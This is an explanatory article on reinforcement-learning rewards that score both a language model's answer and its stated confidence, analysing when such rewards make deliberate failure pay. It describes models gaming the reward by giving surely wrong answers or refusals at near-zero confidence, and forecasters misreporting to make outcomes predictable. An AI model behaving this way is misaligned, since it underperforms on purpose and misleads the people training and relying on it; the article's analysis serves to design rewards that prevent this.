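# Hedging incentives when a model is rewarded for both its answer and its confidence

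## How one reward can score both an answer and a confidence

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, for example by adding "80% confident". The number helps a reader only if it fits the facts, so some researchers now train models with a joint reward, which depends on both whether the answer is right and how well the stated confidence fits the result. The reward adds these two parts together, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on the other. Training might therefore push a model towards worse answers, untrue statements of confidence, or both.

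### What a reward for correctness alone pays for

The usual reward is simpler. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

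Suppose a model has no information about the date. Any date it gives has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess earns 0.0027 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A correct guess earns as much as a correct answer from a model that read the date in a reliable source. Adding "I am 99% sure" or "this is a guess" makes no difference, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

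Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong marking, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and abstaining has none. Published scores on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, but it still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

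Rewarding only correctness encourages a model to guess rather than stay silent. The model's stated confidence can also drift, because it has no effect on the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which models whose confidence was accurate at first became overconfident during this kind of training.

A penalty for errors deals with the first fault. In one version Kalai and colleagues discuss, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the examiner picks. With t = 0.75 the loss is 3 points, and answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. But somebody has to choose t, and a doctor would choose a different value from a quiz player. If the model states a probability instead, each can apply their own threshold to it.

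### When a stated confidence is true

Let the result c be 1 if the grader marks the answer right and 0 if wrong. The stated confidence q is the number between 0 and 1 that the model reports as its chance of being right. The success probability p is the probability, given what the model knows, that the grader will mark that answer right. We define p relative to what the model knows because an answer, once written, is either right or wrong; as Damani and colleagues note, the uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computing time. A trainer observes c, but nobody observes p directly.

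Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. For example, a model is calibrated at 0.7 if about 700 of every thousand answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are right. Two equally accurate models can differ in calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, but only one has confidence that tracks its correctness. Low confidence signals that model's likely errors, while the other model's errors look just like its right answers. They also checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families and found no calibration figures.

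The most common summary of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the answers into bins by stated confidence (typically ten bins), find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

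Calibration error is a poor training target. The model in the example is right 69 times in 100, so it would have zero calibration error if it stated 0.69 for every answer, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader tell better answers from worse ones. The error also depends on the bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, mostly gives a few confidence values, such as 90, 95 and 100, and that going from 10 to 20 bins can change the error by about 13%.

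### Scores that reward the true probability

A better candidate for training is a proper scoring rule, which scores a stated probability so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The idea came from meteorology. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

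Brier's own score is the squared gap between confidence and result, (q − c)², which counts as a penalty. To see why it works, take an answer with success probability p. With probability p the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it is wrong and the penalty is q². The average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term contains q, and it is zero when q = p. Any other report adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between q and p. The second term remains even when the forecaster is perfectly honest, and it depends only on the answer.

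Squaring the distance between q and c is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance, its average would be p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. For p = 0.6 the line slopes downwards and the best report is 1; for p = 0.4 it slopes upwards and the best report is 0. A forecaster under that score should therefore always claim certainty. Under some other scores, reporting the true probability is optimal, but so are other reports. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of the zero–one score, which considers only whether a forecast is above or below one half. This score is proper, but it rates forecasts of 0.6 and 0.99 equally.

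The Brier penalty can also distinguish between forecasts that have the same calibration error. For the 100 answers above, a model that states 0.75 for the first group and 0.6 for the second has a calibration error of zero, and so does a model that states 0.69 for every answer. The first model's average Brier penalty is lower, at 0.2085 compared with 0.2139, because its stated confidence is more informative.

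The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. Its average, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), is also highest at q = p. The two rules differ sharply near certainty. A wrong answer at confidence 0.999 loses just under 1 on the Brier score and about 6.9 on the logarithmic score (natural logarithm), and at confidence 1 the logarithmic loss is infinite. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), which trains models with the logarithmic score, therefore clips the confidence to stay slightly above 0 and slightly below 1. The paper also gives a practical reason to train on a proper score, which is that it needs only the graded result. Because p is hidden, ordinary training by example would first need someone to construct a "correct" confidence for each answer.

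### Putting the two together

In the general joint reward, a model that states confidence q earns f(q) if its answer is right and g(q) if it is wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse this form in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). Correctness-only reward is the special case f = 1, g = 0, which does not depend on q.

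The best-known joint reward comes from Damani and colleagues, who subtract the Brier penalty from the mark for correctness:

R = c − (q − c)².

So f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q². Some values:

| Stated confidence q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

A birthday guess at 90% confidence now loses 0.81 when it is wrong, while the same guess at confidence near 0 loses almost nothing. The first row is a little odd because a right answer at zero confidence earns no more than a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that the lowest reward for a correct attempt equals the highest for an incorrect one.

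Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula's two seemingly unrelated terms from the threshold idea. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and abstaining scores 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when p is above t. The model states q, and a fixed rule answers on its behalf at every threshold up to q and abstains at every threshold above it. The average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 2cq − q², which equals c − (q − c)² because c is either 0 or 1.

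The derivation also shows why misreporting confidence lowers the reward. If q exceeds p, the rule produces an answer at every threshold t between p and q, where abstaining would have earned 2(t − p) more. These losses add up to (q − p)², the same term that appears in the Brier calculation. If q is below p, the total loss is the same, because the rule abstains at thresholds where answering would have earned more.

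### How training turns a reward into behaviour

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) formally defines the aim of reinforcement learning as maximising the expected reward over the training questions and the outputs that the model samples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs and an automatic grader gives each a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make outputs with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable, limiting the size of each step. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and only correctness is rewarded, each right output scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400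 steps, with a reward for correctness and a small formatting requirement, this training raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

When researchers write that a reward gives a model an "incentive", they mean that training makes higher-scoring kinds of output more common, whether or not the model plans or wants anything. Take a group in which all 16 birthdays are wrong. A correctness-only reward gives every output 0, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The joint reward gives a wrong date −0.0025 at 5% confidence and about −0.90 at 95%, so training shifts the model towards lower confidence. But because the reward applies to the whole output, the update makes a higher-scoring output's answer and confidence more probable together, regardless of which one raised the score.

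### A forecaster who chooses the event

In the standard theory, the event is given. A weather forecaster cannot affect whether it rains, so they can improve their expected score only by stating a better probability. A model under a joint reward first writes an answer and then forecasts whether that answer is right, so it can change the event by changing its answer. On the birthday question, it can answer "15 June", which has a probability p of being right of around 1/365 if the model knows nothing, or "30 February", which has p = 0. If it answers "30 February" with a confidence of 0, its forecast is perfect and its Brier penalty is zero.

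Propriety does not prevent this, because it concerns different reports about one event, not which event a forecaster should prefer. Tan and colleagues say that scores that also reward accuracy have been studied relatively little. The closest precedent they found is 1966 work on probability measurement by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. In that setting, recast for language models, a respondent gives several answers with probabilities and earns a constant bonus if the right one is among them. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by generating the answer first and training only the confidence, so the model, like a weather forecaster, reports a probability for a fixed event. This method does not improve the answers.

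Tan and colleagues set two conditions for a reward that trains both an answer and a confidence. The first, which they call "best effort", is that the model should score highest by giving the best answer available. This fails if the model can score better by deliberately giving an answer it expects to be wrong and attaching a low confidence. The second is the familiar condition of proper scoring, that the model should score highest by reporting its true confidence in whatever answer it gives. A reward can meet one condition and fail the other. The Brier penalty alone is strictly proper, but it gives the best possible score to "30 February" at confidence 0, because that answer is certain to be wrong.

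Even a reward that meets both conditions does so only for an agent that cares only about its average reward. Economists who pay people for both an answer and a stated belief worry about agents who also dislike risk, and they call the resulting behaviour hedging, which means choosing an answer or a report so that a gain on one paid task offsets a loss on the other. In work on language models the word usually means vague or doubtful wording, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use it that way when they list hedging beside refusal as a sign of low confidence. A hedge in the economists' sense can be precise. Someone who believes their answer is 75% likely to be right may report "60%" as insurance against its being wrong. This lowers their average reward and narrows its spread, whereas deliberate failure, where a reward allows it, raises the average and requires no dislike of risk.

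## Why a confidence score can make a wrong answer pay

We first consider a risk-neutral agent, which gives the output with the highest expected reward. For each question it has several possible answers, each with its own success probability p, and it can attach any confidence q to any of them. Under a proper score it does best to state q = p, whichever answer it gives. We can therefore compare two answers using only their honest payoffs, where an answer's honest payoff is its expected reward when the agent states q = p.

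### The penalty on its own

With the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, an agent that reports its true confidence (q = p) scores −p(1 − p) on average, because the only other term in the average is zero when q = p. Suppose a question asks for the capital of a country, and the agent's best candidate has p = 0.6. Giving that answer with confidence 0.6 scores −0.24 on average. Answering "banana" with confidence 0 scores 0, the maximum under this reward.

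The payoff is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is −0.25, and rises back to 0 at p = 1. An answer that is certain to be right would therefore earn as much as "banana", but one with p = 0.97 earns −0.029. Nearly every question has an answer that is certain to be wrong, while few have one that is certain to be right. The logarithmic score follows the same pattern, with an honest payoff of −0.67 at p = 0.6 and 0 at p = 0 and p = 1.

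All strictly proper scores have this shape. For a given stated confidence q, the score takes one value if the answer is right and another if it is wrong, so the expected score is a straight line in p. An honest agent gets the highest of these lines at each value of p. The upper edge of these lines can only bend upwards, so its highest point is at one of its ends. A reward for correctness raises the end at p = 1. If the reward is too small, the curve still dips before it climbs, and where it dips the agent gains by moving back towards p = 0.

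### Weighing the penalty against correctness

Put a weight k on the Brier penalty and add 1 point for a right answer:

R = c − k(q − c)².

On average c is p and the squared gap is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). With q = p, the honest payoff is

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k + kp).

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0. Trying therefore beats deliberate failure only if the bracket is positive, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/k. At k = 2 the threshold is 0.5. An answer with p = 0.6 then earns 0.12, but one with p = 0.4 earns −0.08, so the agent does better by answering "banana". The threshold rises to 0.75 at k = 4 and 0.9 at k = 10. It approaches 1 as k grows, and this limit corresponds to using the Brier penalty alone.

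The agent doesn't need a surely wrong answer to profit. Suppose a multiple-choice test forces it to pick one of four options, and it gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. At k = 2, any of the likelier options earns 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, while the unlikely one earns 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.08. The agent picks the option it thinks least likely and truthfully states 10%. To see when this happens in general, subtract the payoff of a worse answer p′ from that of a better answer p:

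(p − p′)(1 − k + k(p + p′)).

The answer more likely to be correct gets a higher expected reward only if the two answers' success probabilities add up to more than 1 − 1/k. At k = 2 the sum must exceed 0.5, so an answer with p = 0.3 gets a lower expected reward than any alternative with p below 0.2.

A model that writes free text can also lower its own success rate. Tan and colleagues describe an agent that tries its best only some of the time and otherwise writes gibberish. If its best answer is correct with probability p = 0.3, trying one time in three lowers its overall success rate to 0.1. Its average reward is then −0.08 if it always states 0.1, compared with −0.12 if it always tries its best and honestly states 0.3. So if the average reward for honest attempts falls anywhere as p rises, the agent can gain by answering worse.

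In all these cases the stated confidence stays accurate and only the answer is distorted, so the problem is hard to spot with measures of calibration. Take 1,000 questions at k = 2, half with a best answer at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.4. An agent that tries to answer every question correctly gets about 650 right. An agent that fails the harder half on purpose gets about 450 right, but it states a confidence of 0 on those 500 wrong answers and 0.9 on the rest, so its calibration error is zero. Its average Brier penalty is also lower, at 0.045 compared with 0.165. Accuracy would reveal the loss here, but Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may rise during training while the model is giving up on some questions, so the fault can go unnoticed.

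The k = 2 reward can be defended as a way to make a model hold back answers that are less than 50% likely to be right. It sets the same threshold as the error penalty of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5, and in general k = 1/(1 − t) reproduces their threshold t. But if the grader counts abstentions as wrong, the k = 2 reward gives "I don't know" the same score as an invented answer at confidence 0. On the multiple-choice test, it rewards choosing the least likely option. Readers also lose answers that are 40% likely to be right, which can be useful when labeled with that probability.

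### The logarithmic score

Now pay 1 point for a right answer and add the logarithmic score at full weight. The honest payoff is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected reward for giving the best answer is −0.07 at p = 0.6 and reaches zero only at about p = 0.648. A model therefore earns more reward on average by deliberately failing any question whose best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right, a wider range than with a Brier penalty of weight 2.

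| Success probability p | Brier penalty alone | Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | Correctness and logarithmic score | Correctness and Brier, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

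The obvious fix is to raise the reward for a correct answer from 1 point to λ. This works with a Brier penalty, but Damani and colleagues show that no finite λ is enough with the logarithmic score. Compared with a surely wrong answer at confidence 0, an answer with a very small probability p of being right gains λp in expected reward. If the agent states confidence p, its penalty is ln(1/p) when the answer is right and much smaller when it is wrong, so the expected penalty is about p(1 + ln(1/p)). The agent should therefore try only if λ exceeds about 1 + ln(1/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks.

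For the birthday question, where a blind guess has p = 1/365, λ must be at least 6.9 for the guess to score higher than "30 February". If the question also asks for the hour of birth, λ must be at least 10.1. For any λ the trainer picks, there are questions hard enough that a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than the best guess.

The practical importance of this depends on the size of the gain. The most an agent can gain by failing is ln(1 + e^(−λ)), which is 0.31 points at λ = 1 but only 0.007 at λ = 5. A trainer can also clip the confidence, which caps the logarithmic penalty. Tan and colleagues consider a logarithmic term divided by ln 202, which is equivalent to λ of about 5.3. The honest payoff then falls as p rises only when p is below 1/203, and they propose clipping the confidence at that value to remove the gain from failing. The impossibility result applies to the unclipped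 score.

### Why equal weights are safe

At k = 1, the threshold 1 − 1/k is zero, so a model can't raise its expected reward by failing deliberately, however unlikely its answer is to be right. Damani and colleagues use this reward and prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's probability of being right. They also prove that when each answer is given with that confidence, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

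The proof takes only a few lines of algebra:

1. The mark for correctness averages p, and the Brier penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p).
2. Since p − p(1 − p) = p², the expected reward is p² − (q − p)².
3. For a given answer, only the last term contains q. It is zero at q = p and lowers the reward everywhere else, which proves the part about confidence.
4. With q = p the reward is p², which rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. This proves the part about the answer.

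The two parts together also mean that a model can't gain by combining a worse answer with a misstated confidence. Any answer earns at most its own p², whatever the stated confidence, and the best answer has the highest p².

A weight of 1 on the Brier penalty is safe because, when an agent swaps a better answer for a worse one, the expected mark for correctness falls by the difference in p, and the honest Brier penalty falls by at most that much. Above weight 1, the weighted penalty can fall by more than the mark does if both answers are unlikely enough. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses a cruder version of this idea for an expert who influences an action and forecasts its result. The organiser pays for how well the action turns out and adds a proper score whose size stays below the smallest gap in expected value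 between any two actions. The Brier penalty doesn't require a minimum gap, because the most it can fall shrinks as the two answers' probabilities get closer.

Damani and colleagues extend the theorem to any bounded proper score, provided the reward for correctness is large enough. For example, a Brier penalty of weight 2 is safe with 2 points for a right answer. The full class of safe rewards is wider, because the reward for a right answer may also vary with the stated confidence.

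The theorem ranks answers but doesn't guarantee a large margin between them. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward under correctness alone, but only 0.01 under the joint reward. For the birthday guess, the gains are 0.0027 and 0.0000075. Suppose the trainer also penalises long outputs, and the penalty for working through a problem is 0.02 points larger than for writing "banana". An agent with a 10% chance of solving the problem would still try under correctness alone, but under the joint reward it would do better to give up.

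### What the theorem assumes

The grade must be binary, because if the grader gives half marks, the same formula can favour a worse answer. Suppose answer A always gets half marks, while answer B gets full marks 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. B has the higher average mark, 0.6 against 0.5. But A with a stated confidence of 0.5 has no Brier penalty and scores 0.5, while B with a stated confidence of 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average. The formula therefore favours A because its mark is easier to predict. Tan and colleagues also assume a right-or-wrong grade and leave partial credit to future work.

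The theorem also assumes that the success probability is known. Damani and colleagues write p for the true probability that an answer is right, but a model can act only on its own estimate. Suppose it puts 90% on an answer that is actually right half the time, and 70% on another that is right 80% of the time. It gives the first answer with a confidence of 0.9 and earns 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 on average, when the second at 0.8 would have earned 0.64. Training may correct such errors, since the second answer scores higher whenever the model samples it, but the theorem describes only the best output, not how to reach it. Tan and colleagues add that the grader's mistakes can affect the stated confidence. A model trained with a lenient grader learns the chance of passing that grader, which is higher than the chance of being right.

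The theorem covers only agents that maximise their average reward, so a risk-averse agent might still hedge.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Scoring an agent on an event it can influence was a problem before language models. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a company's internal market on whether a product will ship on time may encourage sabotage, and that a market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism. A trader who can delay the product knows more about whether it will ship on time than other traders, who can only estimate.

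A mechanism is called principal-aligned if it gives nobody a reason to act against the interests of the person who runs it, and all the proper scoring rules with this property have been characterised. With n participants, the organiser may have to pay on the order of n times as much in the worst case to get this protection. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) mentions the desirable counterpart of sabotage, which is working harder so that the software ships sooner. The reward c − (q − c)² is principal-aligned for a single agent, because a higher chance of success brings a higher expected reward. A trainer also avoids the extra payments, because training rewards are points rather than money.

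An expert who recommends an action and then forecasts its result is a closer parallel to a model that picks an answer and then rates it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give an example in which the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while a poor action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1/m for the best action and 1 for the poor one. With four outcomes, the expert scores four times as much by recommending the poor action. They prove that a rule which rewards both good advice and honest forecasts must, in effect, give or sell the expert shares in the project.

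Their picture of shares fits joint rewards well. Suppose each share in an answer pays 1 point if the answer is right. Because c is either 0 or 1, the reward c − (q − c)² equals 2qc − q², so an agent that states confidence q holds 2q shares and has paid q² for them. At that point, the price of one more share is q. An agent that gives its answer probability p of being right buys until the price reaches p, so it states p as its confidence. Because it holds shares, it also earns more if the answer is right.

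At k = 2 the reward equals (4q − 1)c − 2q². Below a confidence of 0.25, the number of shares, 4q − 1, is negative. The agent has then sold its own answer short, so it gets a higher reward if the answer is wrong than if it is right. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against short-selling in mechanisms with several experts, and the one-agent case shows why. With 1 point for correctness plus the logarithmic score, the number of shares is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which turns negative below a confidence of about 0.27 and falls without limit as q approaches 0. A larger reward for correctness adds a fixed number of shares, so no finite reward can keep the total from turning negative at some low confidence.

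An expert who advises but doesn't choose the action may have to lie to get the more predictable outcome. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest expert expects to score −0.69 if the decision-maker takes the better action and −0.56, a higher score, if they take the worse one. So the expert says that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time, and the decision-maker rejects it, which leaves the false forecast untested. Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other so that none gains from an outcome that is easier to predict.

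### When the forecast itself moves the event

A published forecast can also change the event directly. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecast for them is exactly 70%, they don't get the extra care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.13. Any higher forecast triggers the extra care and raises the expected penalty to at least 0.41. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 70%, which understates their 90% risk and leads to the most deaths.

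Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are called performative. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) calculates how far a forecaster should depart from the true probability when that probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and that chance moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast. An honest forecast of 70% leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to 72.5%. The forecast is still wrong, but the expected penalty falls to 0.205 because the event has become more predictable. Chan also adds audits that fine forecasters for misreporting. Larger fines bring the optimal forecast closer to the truth, but under a strictly proper score no finite fine makes honesty exactly optimal, except when the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

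Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if the forecaster still believes it once it is public. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate, but the Brier penalty is 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for the other two, so among these honest forecasts the AI would avoid 60%. They prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For events with two outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scores that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. They prove that this is impossible for events with more than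 two outcomes.

Unlike these forecasters, a model that answers a question and then rates its own answer affects the event only through the answer, as long as the grader looks only at the answer. An agent that maximises expected reward under a proper score can therefore give a wrong answer and still report its true confidence in it. If the grader also saw the confidence and let it affect the mark, the stated confidence would be a performative forecast, and the agent could gain by misreporting it too.

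### Would anyone train on the score alone?

Damani and colleagues name two earlier projects that used reinforcement learning with a proper confidence score alone, with no added reward for right answers. One used the Brier score, and the other, *Rewarding Doubt*, used a clipped logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence. The warning applies less to *Rewarding Doubt*, because a score alone is harmless when training cannot change the answer.

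Training in stages is a more natural way to fall into this trap. In one experiment in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), the researchers first trained a model for correctness and then trained it further on the confidence reward only. The second stage undid much of the first. The confidence reward rose, but the responses became much shorter, and the model learned to refuse or to write trivial outputs. One reply asked for more context and gave a confidence of 0.003, and another complained that the instruction was unclear and gave 0.005. Tan and colleagues also trained models on the Brier and logarithmic scores alone, as a comparison, and saw accuracy fall almost to zero.

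The weight on the Brier term determines how often a model earns more reward by deliberately failing, so the objection is also wrong to treat the problem as all or nothing. If a trainer keeps the reward for correctness but gives the Brier term a weight of 1.25 to improve calibration, deliberate failure has a higher expected reward than the best answer whenever that answer has less than a 20% chance of being correct. A weight of 2 raises that limit to 50%.

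## Which joint rewards keep the best answer optimal

The weight on the Brier term determines whether a joint reward ever favours a wrong answer, but trainers also use other scores, and checking each by hand would be slow. As before, a model that states confidence q earns f(q) if its answer is right and g(q) if it is wrong. Tan and colleagues give a general test, based on derivatives, for which pairs f and g never favour a wrong answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a test, based on the sale of shares, for the payment of an expert who advises on a decision. The two tests are equivalent for right-or-wrong answers.

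### Three properties of a safe reward

Tan and colleagues call a reward safe, or "non-hackable confidence", if it meets their two conditions, best effort and proper scoring, and is also interpretable. Interpretable means that f, the reward for a right answer, rises with the stated confidence q, and g, the reward for a wrong answer, falls. A reward is weakly safe if it has these three properties with ties allowed. Correctness-only reward is weakly safe because stated confidence doesn't affect it.

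Tan and colleagues prove that every proper score is interpretable, so requiring interpretability adds no restriction. They keep the requirement because it helps when a model can state only certain confidence values. In their experiments, the model picks a whole number n from 0 to 100, which counts as a confidence of (n + 0.5)/101. If p falls between two adjacent permitted values, the best report is one of those two, so it differs from p by less than one step.

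### A test on f and g

The expected reward is p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q). For honesty to be optimal, its slope in q must be zero at q = p, which gives

p·f′(p) = −(1 − p)·g′(p).

A trainer therefore can't choose f and g separately. At a confidence of 0.8, for example, any small rise in the reward for a right answer must lower the reward for a wrong one by four times as much.

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward with smooth f and g is weakly safe if and only if it meets three conditions:

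1. f′(q)/(1 − q) equals −g′(q)/q at every q. Call the common value m(q).
2. m(q) is never negative.
3. f(0) is at least g(0).

If m(q) is positive everywhere, the reward is strictly safe. (Where f or g has no value at 0, its limit takes its place.)

Comparing f and g at zero confidence is enough to rule out deliberate failure everywhere, because the honest payoff has slope f(p) − g(p) at every p. When p rises a little, a right answer becomes more likely and a wrong one less likely, which changes the expected reward by f(p) − g(p) per unit of p. The stated confidence q rises too, but near its best value a small change in q has almost no effect on the expected reward, so it adds nothing to the slope. Because f rises and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at zero. If it isn't negative there, the honest payoff never falls as p rises.

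For a proper score, then, the check takes one subtraction:

| Reward | f(q) − g(q) | Value at q = 0 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 1 | Weakly |
| Correctness and Brier, weight k | 1 − k + 2kq | 1 − k | If k is at most 1 |
| Brier penalty alone | 2q − 1 | −1 | No |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight k | 1 + k·ln(q/(1 − q)) | −∞ | No |
| Logarithmic score alone | ln(q/(1 − q)) | −∞ | No |
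| Brier–log hybrid: f = q, g = q + ln(1 − q) | −ln(1 − q) | 0 | Yes |

A larger mark for correctness adds a constant to the second column, which rescues any Brier weight but not the logarithmic score.

Tan and colleagues also list intervals on which an otherwise unsafe reward is safe. The Brier penalty alone is safe for p between 0.5 and 1, and correctness plus a Brier penalty of weight 2 is safe between 0.25 and 1. These results apply only when the model chooses between answers that both lie inside the interval, but a model can also choose an answer outside it. Under the Brier penalty alone, an answer with p = 0.97 earns more than one with p = 0.9, but less than a deliberately wrong answer such as "banana" given with confidence 0.

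A trainer can close this gap by forbidding any confidence below the start of the interval. A surely wrong answer must then carry the lowest permitted confidence, where right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by failing on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could never state less than 50%, which is a severe restriction. The clipping that Tan and colleagues propose for a lightly weighted logarithmic term works the same way but barely restricts the model. They find a truncated logarithmic score as early as 1966, in Shuford, Albert and Massengill's *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, which was about scoring students who attach probabilities to their answers.

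### The same test as a sale of shares

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's share interpretation, a firm can first give its expert some shares in the project, then offer more at a rising price. The number of shares the expert buys reveals their forecast.

Any joint reward can be written in these terms. Since c is 0 or 1, the reward equals

g(q) + [f(q) − g(q)]·c.

A model that states confidence q holds f(q) − g(q) shares, bought for a total of −g(q). For correctness plus Brier, this gives the 2q shares found earlier. With the Brier penalty alone, the model holds 2q − 1 shares, which is negative when q is below one half. At q = 0.3 it holds −0.4 shares, so it loses 0.49 points if its answer is right and only 0.09 if it is wrong.

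The three conditions now have a plain reading. If q rises slightly, the holding grows by f′ − g′, which equals m(q), and the cost grows by −g′, which equals q·m(q). So:

- Condition 1 sets the price of the next share at exactly q.
- Condition 2 means that a more confident model never holds fewer shares.
- Condition 3 means that the model doesn't start with a negative holding. Since the holding never shrinks as q rises, it can't be negative later.

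The function m(q) is thus the number of shares on sale around price q. Oesterheld and Conitzer's version is slightly more general, because it also lets the firm sell a block of shares at a single price, where f and g jump.

The expert's price list must not depend on the action the expert recommends. For a language model, this means f and g must be the same for every answer. If a trainer halved the penalty for errors in answers that cite a source, the model could gain by switching to a less accurate answer with a citation.

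### Hard questions get a weak incentive

The slope of the honest payoff equals the number of shares held at q = p, because if p rises by 0.01, each share is worth 0.01 more.

Under correctness alone, the slope is always 1. Under correctness plus Brier, it is 2p, which explains the thin margins noted earlier for unlikely answers. This combined reward keeps the best answer optimal, but it gives the model little incentive to improve on hard questions, where p is low. When p is above one half, the incentive is stronger than under correctness alone.

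Every strictly safe reward favors improvement on easy questions over improvement on hard ones. Suppose a trainer scales the expected reward for honest confidence to run from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, as it does under both of these rewards. Its average slope is then 1. The slope at p is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer when the model states q = p. This difference grows with q, so the slope is below 1 on the hardest questions and above 1 on the easiest. The trainer can reduce this tilt but not remove it. With a Brier weight of 0.5, the slope is 0.5 + p, so it never falls below half its value under correctness alone, but the penalty for a misstated confidence is also halved, to 0.5(q − p)².

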